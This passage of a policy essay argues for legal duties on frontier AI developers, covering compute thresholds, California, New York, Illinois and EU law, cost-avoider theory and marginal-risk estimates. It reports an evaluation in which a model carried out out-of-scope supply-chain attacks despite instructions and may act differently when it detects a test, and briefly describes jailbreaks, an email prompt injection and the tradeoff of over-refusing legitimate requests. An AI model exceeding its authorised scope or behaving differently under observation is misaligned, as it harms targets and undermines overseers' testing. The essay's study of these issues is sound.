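# The case for placing obligations on developers of frontier general-purpose AI models

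## Frontier models, their developers and the kinds of obligation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models and sell access to them, and many other businesses build products on them. For years the law regulated AI mainly through its uses. An employer who screened job applicants with software, for example, had to obey anti-discrimination law no matter who had written the software. Since 2024 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have also placed legal duties on the developer, meaning the company that trains a model and decides whether and how to release it.

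Supporters of these duties give four main reasons: some capabilities are dangerous in any setting, some risks arise before release, developers alone hold certain information, and developers are few enough for a government to supervise. Many opponents answer that harm comes from what people do with a model, and that the law should regulate only that use. Others accept a duty to publish information but would not make developers pay for harm that others do with their models. Comparing these positions requires knowing who does what to a model before it reaches the public, which companies the laws cover, and what the laws might require of them.

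### From training run to end user

To train a new language model, a company gathers an enormous body of text and code, reserves many thousands of specialised chips, and for weeks or months runs a program that adjusts the model's weights. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (full text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, under *California SB 53*, 2025). For practical purposes the weights are the model, and they are stored in a file that can be copied. Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across much of the internet. In post-training, the developer uses worked examples and reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to make the model follow instructions, reason at length and refuse certain requests. The developer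 controls the data, the computing budget, the weights and which employees can access them.

Next, or at the same time, the developer tests the model. It measures how well the model does ordinary work and looks for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon. It also chooses safeguards, which include training the model to refuse, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and limits on who gets access. It may give outside evaluators access to the model, which SB 53 does not count as deployment. Often the developer's own engineers are already using the model to write code or run experiments, and during this internal deployment the developer is the model's maker, host and user.

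The developer then chooses how to release the model, which determines how much control it keeps. If it offers the model through an API (an interface for sending requests and receiving answers), the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud partner. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download and run them. Users of an open-weight model can retrain it and remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

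There is usually another company between the developer and the public. For example, a firm might build a note-taking assistant for hospitals. The firm writes the standing instructions, connects the model to patient records, decides which actions the assistant may take without asking, and may fine-tune the model on medical text. The hospital that buys the assistant decides which staff use it and what a doctor must check. Under *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission service desk), the firm is a "downstream provider" and the hospital is a "deployer". People in policy debates often call both deployers because both use somebody else's model. The end user, here the doctor, controls the request and what happens after the answer.

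One company can play several of these roles. OpenAI trains models and also sells Codex, a program that lets a model operate a computer. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls such programs "harnesses" and notes that the model inside one may or may not be a frontier model. A company can also move from one role to another. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, explains that under the European Commission's guidance a business that modifies another company's model counts as the provider of a new model only in certain cases, so light customisation does not trigger the developer's duties. New York's rule is simpler, because companies that only use, host, license or build on other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI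 Developers* (2026).

Some parties do not fit well into the chain. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels regulation research centre CERRE, singles out the cloud platforms that host many models. These platforms could be pivotal for monitoring risk, but the AI Act barely provides for them.

### Which models and which companies the laws cover

In everyday use, the models called "frontier" change as developers release new ones. Sexton listed seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since released newer models. A statute needs a definition stable enough for a company to know whether it must comply, and legislators have mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

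Developers have generally obtained more capable models by training larger networks on more data, which takes more operations. The total number of operations, or training compute, is therefore a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers can also plan this total, and regulators can estimate it, before training ends, when nobody yet knows the model's capabilities.

The European Union uses two training-compute thresholds. A model generally counts as general-purpose if it took at least 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), though the guidelines allow some models that meet these criteria to be excluded and some that don't to be included. Models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties. Under *Article 51* (European Commission,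 consolidated text of July 2026), a model is presumed to be in that class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold.

California, New York and Illinois set the figure ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Their laws also define a "large frontier developer" as one whose revenue exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year, and California and Illinois include affiliates' revenue in that total. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish a full safety framework. A well-funded laboratory with a huge model but little revenue would therefore have fewer obligations.

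SB 53's sponsors raised the revenue threshold from 100 million dollars to answer opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York began with a compute-based test for large developers and later replaced it with California's revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A worked example gives a sense of scale. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, covers two ways of estimating compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's size. For a standard language model, the usual rule of thumb for the second method is six operations per parameter per token (a token is a fragment of text). A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data comes to

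6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

That is over the European line and a little more than a quarter of the way to the American one.

*Recital 111*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, describes compute only as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticize the proxy much more strongly in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It improved on its predecessors largely through reinforcement learning and through extra computation when answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

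Counting training operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include operations used to generate synthetic training data. The EU's recital includes them. California's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" but does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could in principle have a different official total in each jurisdiction.

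A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Sexton, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that by June 2025 at least 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations and only a handful with more than 10^26. By 2030, 239 models are projected to exceed 10^26, and many of them will be far behind the frontier by then.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base obligations on the characteristics of the company, for example by covering any firm that spends more than a billion dollars a year on advanced AI research and development. They also argue that a law should not simply wait for a developer to find a dangerous capability, because that would reward the developer for not looking. Governor Gavin Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* after he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. In that report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025)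 write that thresholds are imperfect but necessary, and that lawmakers should be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as the number.

### What a law can ask of a developer

"Regulating frontier AI" can mean anything from filling in a form to paying for a disaster. The table runs roughly from light to heavy.

| Obligation | What the developer must do | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | File its identity and basic details with an agency | Transparency |
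| Publication | Publish its safety plans and summaries of its test results | Transparency |
| Incident reporting | Tell an agency about serious failures by a deadline | Transparency |
| Testing | Examine the model for dangerous capabilities | Conduct |
| Outside audit | Submit to checks by an independent firm | Conduct |
| Security | Protect the weights against theft and tampering | Conduct |
| Orders to stop | Halt training, release or use when an agency says so | Conduct |
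| Liability | Pay those whom the model harmed | Liability |

Transparency duties require the developer to disclose information to the public or an agency, but leave it largely free to act as it likes. Conduct duties require it to do something or refrain from something. Liability sets no requirements in advance but makes the developer pay for harm afterwards. It can depend on fault, as in negligence, where the injured party must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer must pay regardless of how much care it took.

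The first two groups overlap more than the table suggests. SB 53, usually described as a transparency law, leaves the content of the safety framework largely to the developer but requires large developers to "implement" and "comply with" the frameworks they publish. A voluntary promise about testing or security therefore becomes binding once it is on the company's website, at least until the company publishes a revised version with its reasons. Security duties can also fall into either group. A law can require a developer to describe how it guards its weights or to guard them to some standard, and only the second requirement gives a regulator grounds to object when a developer accurately reports that its security is poor.

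Someone can support one of these obligations without supporting the others, and legislators have combined them in different ways. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to publish safety plans and take reasonable care, and would have let the state's attorney general seek damages. SB 53 kept the publication requirement but imposes no downstream liability on developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Its sponsors also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Illinois then adopted California's approach but added an audit requirement. From 2028, its large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires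 registration, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

A law can also offer developers less liability in return for transparency. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it meets conditions that include publishing a safety protocol.

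Scholars also treat these obligations separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan think some kind of meaningful transparency requirement is warranted. They describe a range of regulation that at its strictest resembles nuclear regulation, with site licences and continuous inspection. They decline to say how far along that range a government should go, partly because they may disagree with each other.

### Rules for models and rules for uses

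The choice of obligation depends on what should trigger it, which is disputed. A model-level duty applies to making, holding or releasing a model, whatever anyone later does with it, while a use-level rule applies to a particular activity, such as hiring or medical diagnosis. The case for use-level rules is that they leave developers free to experiment and apply where the harm occurs, often under a regulator who already knows the field. The case for model-level duties is that they put the paperwork on a few large firms and leave everyone else free to adopt the technology. Use-level rules can be too broad. Texas's HB 1709, a use-level bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required impact assessments wherever AI could materially affect access to work, credit or other services, and on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading a company might have needed one to advertise a job on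 social media. Model-level duties can miss whatever a deployer adds. Sexton warns that they will not cover agent programs such as Codex and OpenClaw, and CERRE finds that agents shift much of the relevant risk to choices made at deployment. A government can have both kinds of rule, as the EU does in the AI Act, which has one chapter for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose models.

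## What makes a party the right one to carry a duty

A government that already regulates the uses of AI needs a further reason to place duties on developers. Supporters of such duties appeal to the general principle that a duty should fall on the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, knows enough to do so, and is within reach of the law. Different parties often meet different criteria. A bank robber could prevent the robbery at no cost by not committing it, but the police may never find him, so regulators also require banks to protect their vaults.

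### The cheapest cost avoider

The prevention criterion comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law under which injured people claim compensation. At the time, liability mostly depended on fault. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that Calabresi wanted simpler rules that held the "cheapest cost avoider" strictly liable. He aimed to minimise the total cost of injuries, precautions, spreading losses and running the legal system.

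In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) reason that people with perfect knowledge and free bargaining would reach an efficient arrangement wherever the law first placed the cost of accidents. Real bargaining is expensive, so the law's initial choice matters. They argue that when nobody is certain an activity is worth its cost to society, the cost should go to the party best placed to make that comparison. For accidents and pollution, this suggests the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily bargain with the cheapest avoider to prevent the harm.

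Who is initially liable for a harm can affect whether anyone prevents it. Suppose a flaw in a model causes $10 million of harm a year, spread evenly across 1,000 deployers. The developer could fix it for $2 million a year, or each deployer could run a filter for $20,000 a year, $20 million in total. If deployers must pay for the harm, each owes $10,000 a year and won't buy a filter that costs twice as much. Together they would gain by paying the developer to fix the flaw, but all 1,000 would have to agree on how to split the bill, and each would prefer the others to pay. If the developer must pay for the harm, it will fix the flaw because that costs less.

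Calabresi and Melamed's last step is to choose between relying on market incentives like these and ordering a precaution directly. The principle therefore helps to decide who should carry a burden, but not whether that burden should be regulation or liability, a choice the economist Steven Shavell later analysed. Calabresi and Melamed also accept that a society may assign costs for reasons of distribution or justice.

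### Applying the criteria to AI

The cheapest avoider is often hard to identify. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, give the example of a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the text could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. They expect reasonable people to disagree about which precaution was cheapest. They suggest looking first to developers and deployers for unpredictable failures such as invented facts, and to the end user for deliberate misuse. For output that is harmful in every context, such as child sexual abuse material, they suggest everyone in the production chain might be jointly liable.

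Greater model autonomy strengthens the case for placing a duty on the developer rather than the operator. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several analyses in which developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. In those analyses, operators can do less to prevent harm as a model becomes more autonomous or as the developer's knowledge advantage over them grows.

Deliberate misuse is a harder case for supporters of developer duties, because the misuser could prevent the harm with almost no effort. Supporters answer that the law cannot always reach the misuser. Curl and Rozenshtein note that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction, which excludes many foreign adversaries and anonymous criminals. The law may then have to rely on a gatekeeper, legal scholars' term for someone who can block the misuser.

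Knowledge about the risks of a general-purpose model is divided between its developer and its deployers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts this with single-purpose systems, which developers and deployers often build together, so both can foresee the likely harms. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the developer of a general-purpose model understands its limitations and known failure modes but doesn't know how people will use it. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities therefore suits the developer better than a duty to foresee every misuse of a hospital's note-taking assistant built on the model.

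*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on who is responsible for 24 risks from AI. The median rating for developers of general-purpose models was "highly" or "primarily" responsible for nearly all of these risks. Ratings for governance bodies were similarly high, while those for users were moderate at most. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so the ratings cannot establish that developers are the party able to prevent harm at the lowest cost.

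### The founding statement of 2023

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, turned these considerations into a case for regulating frontier developers. They begin with three problems.

Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computation, but particular skills can improve suddenly, though this is disputed. Users also find abilities the developer missed. For example, they discovered that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step.

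Keeping a deployed model from causing harm is also difficult. People find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email to make an AI email assistant send out its owner's data.

Finally, capabilities spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less. Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them online. The next month, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on an OpenAI model's answers to try to recreate ChatGPT.

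Anderljung and colleagues conclude that rules for identifiable users in a few safety-critical sectors may fail, because a dangerous capability could reach criminals and hostile governments that such rules do not bind. They want regulation to cover development, release and the period after release, and propose three building blocks:

1. A process for setting safety standards for frontier developers.
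2. Registration and reporting requirements, so that regulators can see what developers are doing.
3. Ways to ensure compliance, such as an agency with enforcement powers or a licence to deploy or even develop a frontier model.

The second block is a transparency duty and the third would enforce conduct duties. None of the three is liability for harm.

Unexpected capabilities also complicate the knowledge criterion, because a developer that can be surprised by its own model cannot report every danger. Supporters have to rely on a weaker claim, that the developer can find out more easily than anyone else because it has the weights, the training records and the staff. That claim is plausible before release, but afterwards millions of users may discover things that the developer's testers did not, which is why the proposed standards include monitoring and fresh risk assessments.

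Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with an AI developer or its research laboratory: Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (OpenAI), Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho (Google DeepMind), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), and Sara Hooker (Cohere For AI). The paper states that authorship does not imply that an author endorses every claim or that the author's organisation endorses the paper. Readers can take the affiliations as a sign of expertise, or as a conflict of interest because expensive rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors.

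In 2023 the case was partly a forecast. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that deployed models did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet their definition. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an article on British policy, Ritchie accepts that the case still relied on hypothetical capabilities in 2024 but says this has changed. He cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of previously unknown security vulnerabilities.

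### The four arguments

The case for developer duties consists of four arguments, each of which can fail at a different premise.

The capability argument serves the prevention criterion:

1. Some capabilities could enable severe harm in any setting, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon.
2. The model itself supplies most of such a capability, and the developer controls its training and initial safeguards.
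3. Rules for particular uses do not stop people who intend to break them.
4. Therefore, the developer should have a duty to look for these capabilities and limit access to them.

The pre-release argument also serves prevention:

1. A model can cause severe harm before release, for example if someone steals the weights or internal deployment goes wrong.
2. At that stage there is no outside deployer or customer who could prevent the harm.
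3. Therefore, rules for outside deployers and customers cannot cover this risk, and the developer should have a duty to manage it.

The information argument serves the knowledge criterion:

1. Regulators, deployers and the public need facts about a model's training, tests and failures to judge its risks.
2. The developer holds many of these facts, and others cannot obtain them cheaply or at all.
3. The developer has commercial reasons to withhold some of them.
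4. Therefore, the law should require the developer to disclose them.

The chokepoint argument serves the reach criterion:

1. An agency can supervise a few large, known companies more closely than thousands of deployers or millions of users.
2. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and most people who want frontier capabilities must get them from those companies.
3. Therefore, a duty on developers covers more activity for the same supervisory effort.

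The chokepoint argument cannot justify a duty by itself, because the fact that developers are easy to supervise is not a reason to supervise them. It becomes useful once another argument has identified something they should do. The British Labour Party's 2024 manifesto combined the two by promising binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. Britain had until then regulated AI at the point of use, and the Labour government had still not passed the promised rules when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) was written. The paper adds that, given how the industry is organised, general-purpose frontier systems will often be the first to develop dangerous capabilities.

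### One careless deployer in a thousand

A simple calculation shows how prevention and reach work together. Suppose 1,000 companies build products on the same model. Each independently has a 0.99 probability of being careful, meaning that its checks would stop someone who wants to misuse the model. The probability that all of them are careful is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. On average, ten are careless, and a misuser who can choose among them needs to find only one. More care by each deployer helps less than one might expect. At 0.999, the probability that all are careful is still only 0.37, and raising it to 0.95 would require each deployer to be careful with a probability of about 0.99995.

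If the developers run the check instead, the chance that all of them succeed is about 0.93 (0.99^7), since Sexton's list of frontier models had seven developers. The improvement comes entirely from the smaller number of companies. Ritchie makes a similar point about resistance to jailbreaks. A government can ask the frontier companies for it once, or ask intermediaries thousands of times, even though the intermediaries lack both the expertise and the means to provide it.

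The example assumes for simplicity that each deployer's carefulness is independent of the others'. If all the deployers bought the same screening software, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the probability that all were careful could be as high as 0.99. The example also applies only where one careless deployer could be enough to cause a disaster. In hiring discrimination, ten careless employers out of 1,000 harm only their own applicants, so a use-level rule that the other 990 obey prevents most of the harm.

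A larger assumption is that the developer's check works. A misuser can try many jailbreaks on one developer, just as he can try many deployers. If the check stops each jailbreak with probability 0.99 and he tries 1,000 independent ones, the chance that it stops them all is again 0.00004. A developer that hosts its model can at least notice repeated attempts and fix the weakness for every deployer at once, which it cannot do with an open-weight model.

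The example also assumes that the check does not block much legitimate use. Anderljung and colleagues describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. Suppose ten out of a million requests come from misusers, and a check wrongly refuses one per cent of legitimate requests. It would block about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop at most ten dangerous ones. That may be acceptable if the ten could lead to a biological weapon, but it would be unreasonable if they would only produce spam.

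The tradeoff is worse for developers because they can know less than deployers about who is using the model. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that detailed knowledge of virology could help someone make a weapon or speed up vaccine research, depending on who is asking and why. A deployer that serves a vaccine laboratory knows who its users are, while the developer may see only the text of their requests. The developer could relax its check for verified laboratories, but it would then rely on the deployers serving them to be careful.

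### Shared control

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web software Drupal, argues that responsibility should follow control, and that several parties control what an AI system does. His example in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) is a coding agent. The model can write a command that deletes a database, but the product builder and the database's owner set the permissions that determine whether the command runs. On this view, a law that covers only the developer's decision to release the model leaves out the people who could still have prevented the harm.

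This is a good objection to making developers solely responsible but a weak one to giving them any duties, and Buytaert does not use it to argue against all developer duties. He would make developers responsible for testing and release decisions, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. He is much more reluctant to let a government block a release, and would require clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that the block would meaningfully reduce the danger.

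*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a further, economic reason for sharing duties. It draws on accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party exempt from liability will invest too little in preventing it. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step can be held liable, but the designer of the memory system that caused the error cannot.

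Requiring two precautions wastes money if either would be enough, so in that case the cheapest cost avoider should act alone. Both parties should act when each precaution covers what the other misses. The hospital assistant is closer to this second case, since the developer can make the model less likely to invent a diagnosis and the doctor can check the note against the patient. Stolen weights are different because the hospital could not have protected the developer's servers.

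Shared duties must also match what each party can do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users who lacked practical control. It also notes that companies building agents depend on the model developer for assurances about how the model behaves. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem. A company that changes an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, but the original provider must help it comply.

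## Dangerous capabilities that do not depend on context

The capability argument assumes that some capabilities could enable severe harm in any setting. Safety engineers have traditionally assumed that a product's safety can be judged only in the setting where it is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it needs limits on how hard it can press against frail people, while in a factory the most important precaution may be a way to disable it before maintenance. Frontier developers assess their models differently. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, sets thresholds for abilities such as automating a cyberattack or helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat, largely without reference to any particular product.

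Even a simple component is hard to assess if its use is unknown. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel or only to the rear axle. Engineers who don't know which have to analyse every possible arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, too many for any developer to analyse. Supporters of developer duties therefore need a narrower claim.

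### Capability, propensity and harm

A capability is something a model can do when someone tries to make it. A propensity is something it tends to do, whether or not anyone asks. Harm is the resulting damage to people, and it usually also requires that someone give the model access to a target and that the target's defences fail.

An experiment from September 2026 illustrates the difference between capability and propensity. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran it through a simulated security test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, although the targets were out of scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs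 and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

These percentages mainly measure propensity, since a highly skilled model that kept to its task would score zero. They also partly reflect capability, because a model can't complete an attack that it lacks the skill for. Propensity also varies with the setting. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and office environments Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or potentially destructive actions. Both findings can be true, and AISI warns that Astra may have behaved differently in AISI's test after detecting signs of a simulation. Predictions of what a model will tend to do therefore have to specify the setting, which makes it hard to claim that a propensity holds in "any setting".

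The claim is that some capabilities are dangerous in any user's hands, so the setting of use adds little to the assessment. Not every use is harmful, but a developer that offers such a capability to millions of unscreened people can expect a few of them to be malicious. If one successful misuse could kill thousands, the developer can see the danger without knowing what everyone else is doing.

### The dispute over "model properties"

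The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected this way of thinking in March 2024, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on how someone uses it.
2. The model cannot see that use, and a malicious user can hide it.
3. A model that tries to prevent misuse will therefore help some malicious users and refuse many innocent ones.
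4. Therefore, the main defences should be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output.

Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about deliberate misuse and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, and they don't consider safety training useless. They would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, because a host can study hundreds of requests from the same account together. For a closed model, that duty would usually fall on the developer or its cloud partner, so they are arguing more against relying on built-in safety than against placing duties on developers.

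Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, replied that May in his newsletter, *Jural Networks*. He argued that AI safety is sometimes a model property, in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself. He thought that other measures belong in the surrounding system or the setting of use, and that blanket statements against either kind of measure are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, but they leave open whether the cases where safety is a model property are a few peculiar exceptions or include some of the gravest risks.

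Later theoretical work supports the premise that a model cannot determine how people will use its answers. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) considers an attacker who can imitate a legitimate user's request and conversation history. In the simplest case, the imitation is perfect, so the model must answer both people equally often. A model that answers 95% of legitimate requests will then also answer 95% of the attacker's, and cutting the attacker's share to 1% means refusing 99% of legitimate requests. The paper concludes that useful capability, reliable safety and open access cannot coexist.

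This is a problem for safeguards that rely on guessing the user's intentions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it also supports O'Keefe's argument. If the model can't distinguish good uses from bad ones, and the bad ones would be catastrophic, someone has to decide whether the model should have the capability at all, or who should have access to it. The developer makes those decisions for the model as a whole, before any deployer is involved.

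Such a blunt restriction is an extreme case of the tradeoff Anderljung and colleagues described between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restrictions like this are sometimes justified. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the image consented. They conceded the point but still thought refusing all requests for nudity was a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike refusing all requests for emails.

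### Phishing emails and marginal risk

A phishing email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary message about a project deadline, identical to one an honest colleague or marketing department would send. The malicious part is the web page or file, which the model has no access to. To be sure that a model could not write phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. A scanner on the recipient's side can check the link, and companies have used such scanners for a couple of decades. The claim that dangerous capabilities do not depend on context fails for phishing, because whether an email is harmful depends almost entirely on how it is used.

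Fraudsters could also write such emails long before language models existed. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want evaluators to measure a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A simplified formula for the marginal risk per year is

n × (q₁ − q₀) × H,

where n is the number of people who attempt a harmful act, q₀ is each one's chance of success with existing tools, q₁ is the chance with the new model, and H is the harm from a success. A model that recites a dangerous recipe adds nothing if everyone who wants the recipe can already find it. The formula leaves out the possibility that an easier method would tempt more people to try.

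In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor, drawing on work with a larger group of researchers, judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically detecting software vulnerabilities and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. Estimates like these go out of date because every release changes the baseline. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, but cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat frontier models' most recent jumps in capability.

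A moving baseline can also hide a large total change. Suppose ten models come out one after another and each raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth. The attacker ends up 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start (1.1^10), but every developer can truthfully say its model made only a small difference. A regulator that used marginal risk would therefore need to compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with its latest rival.

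### Advice on a pathogen

Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same reasoning to biological weapons. They wrote that information about making pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, keeping cells alive in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. Most of a would-be terrorist's questions would be about general biology, so a model that could not help him at all would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

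In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training, but no instruction in the techniques. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

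The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. On this measure, the models of mid-2025 did not make novices noticeably more dangerous.

The result is weaker than it looks because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They then pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, which suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

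Without AI, 55.3% of novices succeeded at cell culture, far more than the researchers had expected. This matters because keeping cells alive was one of the parts Narayanan and Kapoor considered hard. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded, so AI may have made the task easier still. Models were less useful for assembling pieces of DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

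Whether a 1.4-fold improvement would matter depends on the rest of the formula. Suppose ten people a year try to start an epidemic, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, and a success would kill a million people. These invented figures give an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. The trial's central estimate, a 1.42-fold improvement, would add 420. The top of the interval would add 1,620, and the bottom would subtract 260. But if each person's initial chance were one in a billion, the same improvement would add almost nothing. Nobody knows the real chance, so people can accept the trial's results and still disagree about the danger.

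The trial also did not require participants to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case at the frontier, because models, tools and users' skills are all improving. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had reached its first capability threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not its second, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. These are a developer's judgements about its own models, and they do not show how much a novice would achieve in a laboratory.

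Narayanan and Kapoor may have overestimated the drawbacks of limiting this capability. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats capability control as a separate goal from alignment, describes three ways for a developer to impose hard limits: choosing the training data, altering the model's weights or internal representations, and adding controls around the finished system. It recommends combining them because each has its own weaknesses. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, though fine-tuning could undo it. Protein models are specialised, so the result may not carry over to general-purpose models. If it did, a developer could withhold some dangerous biology without refusing all bioengineering requests.

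### An agent that breaks into networks

A fraudster with a well-written phishing email still has to set up the malicious page or file it links to, but someone with a capable cyber agent may have to supply little more than an objective and a network connection. AISI measures this kind of capability with "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for a model to attack.

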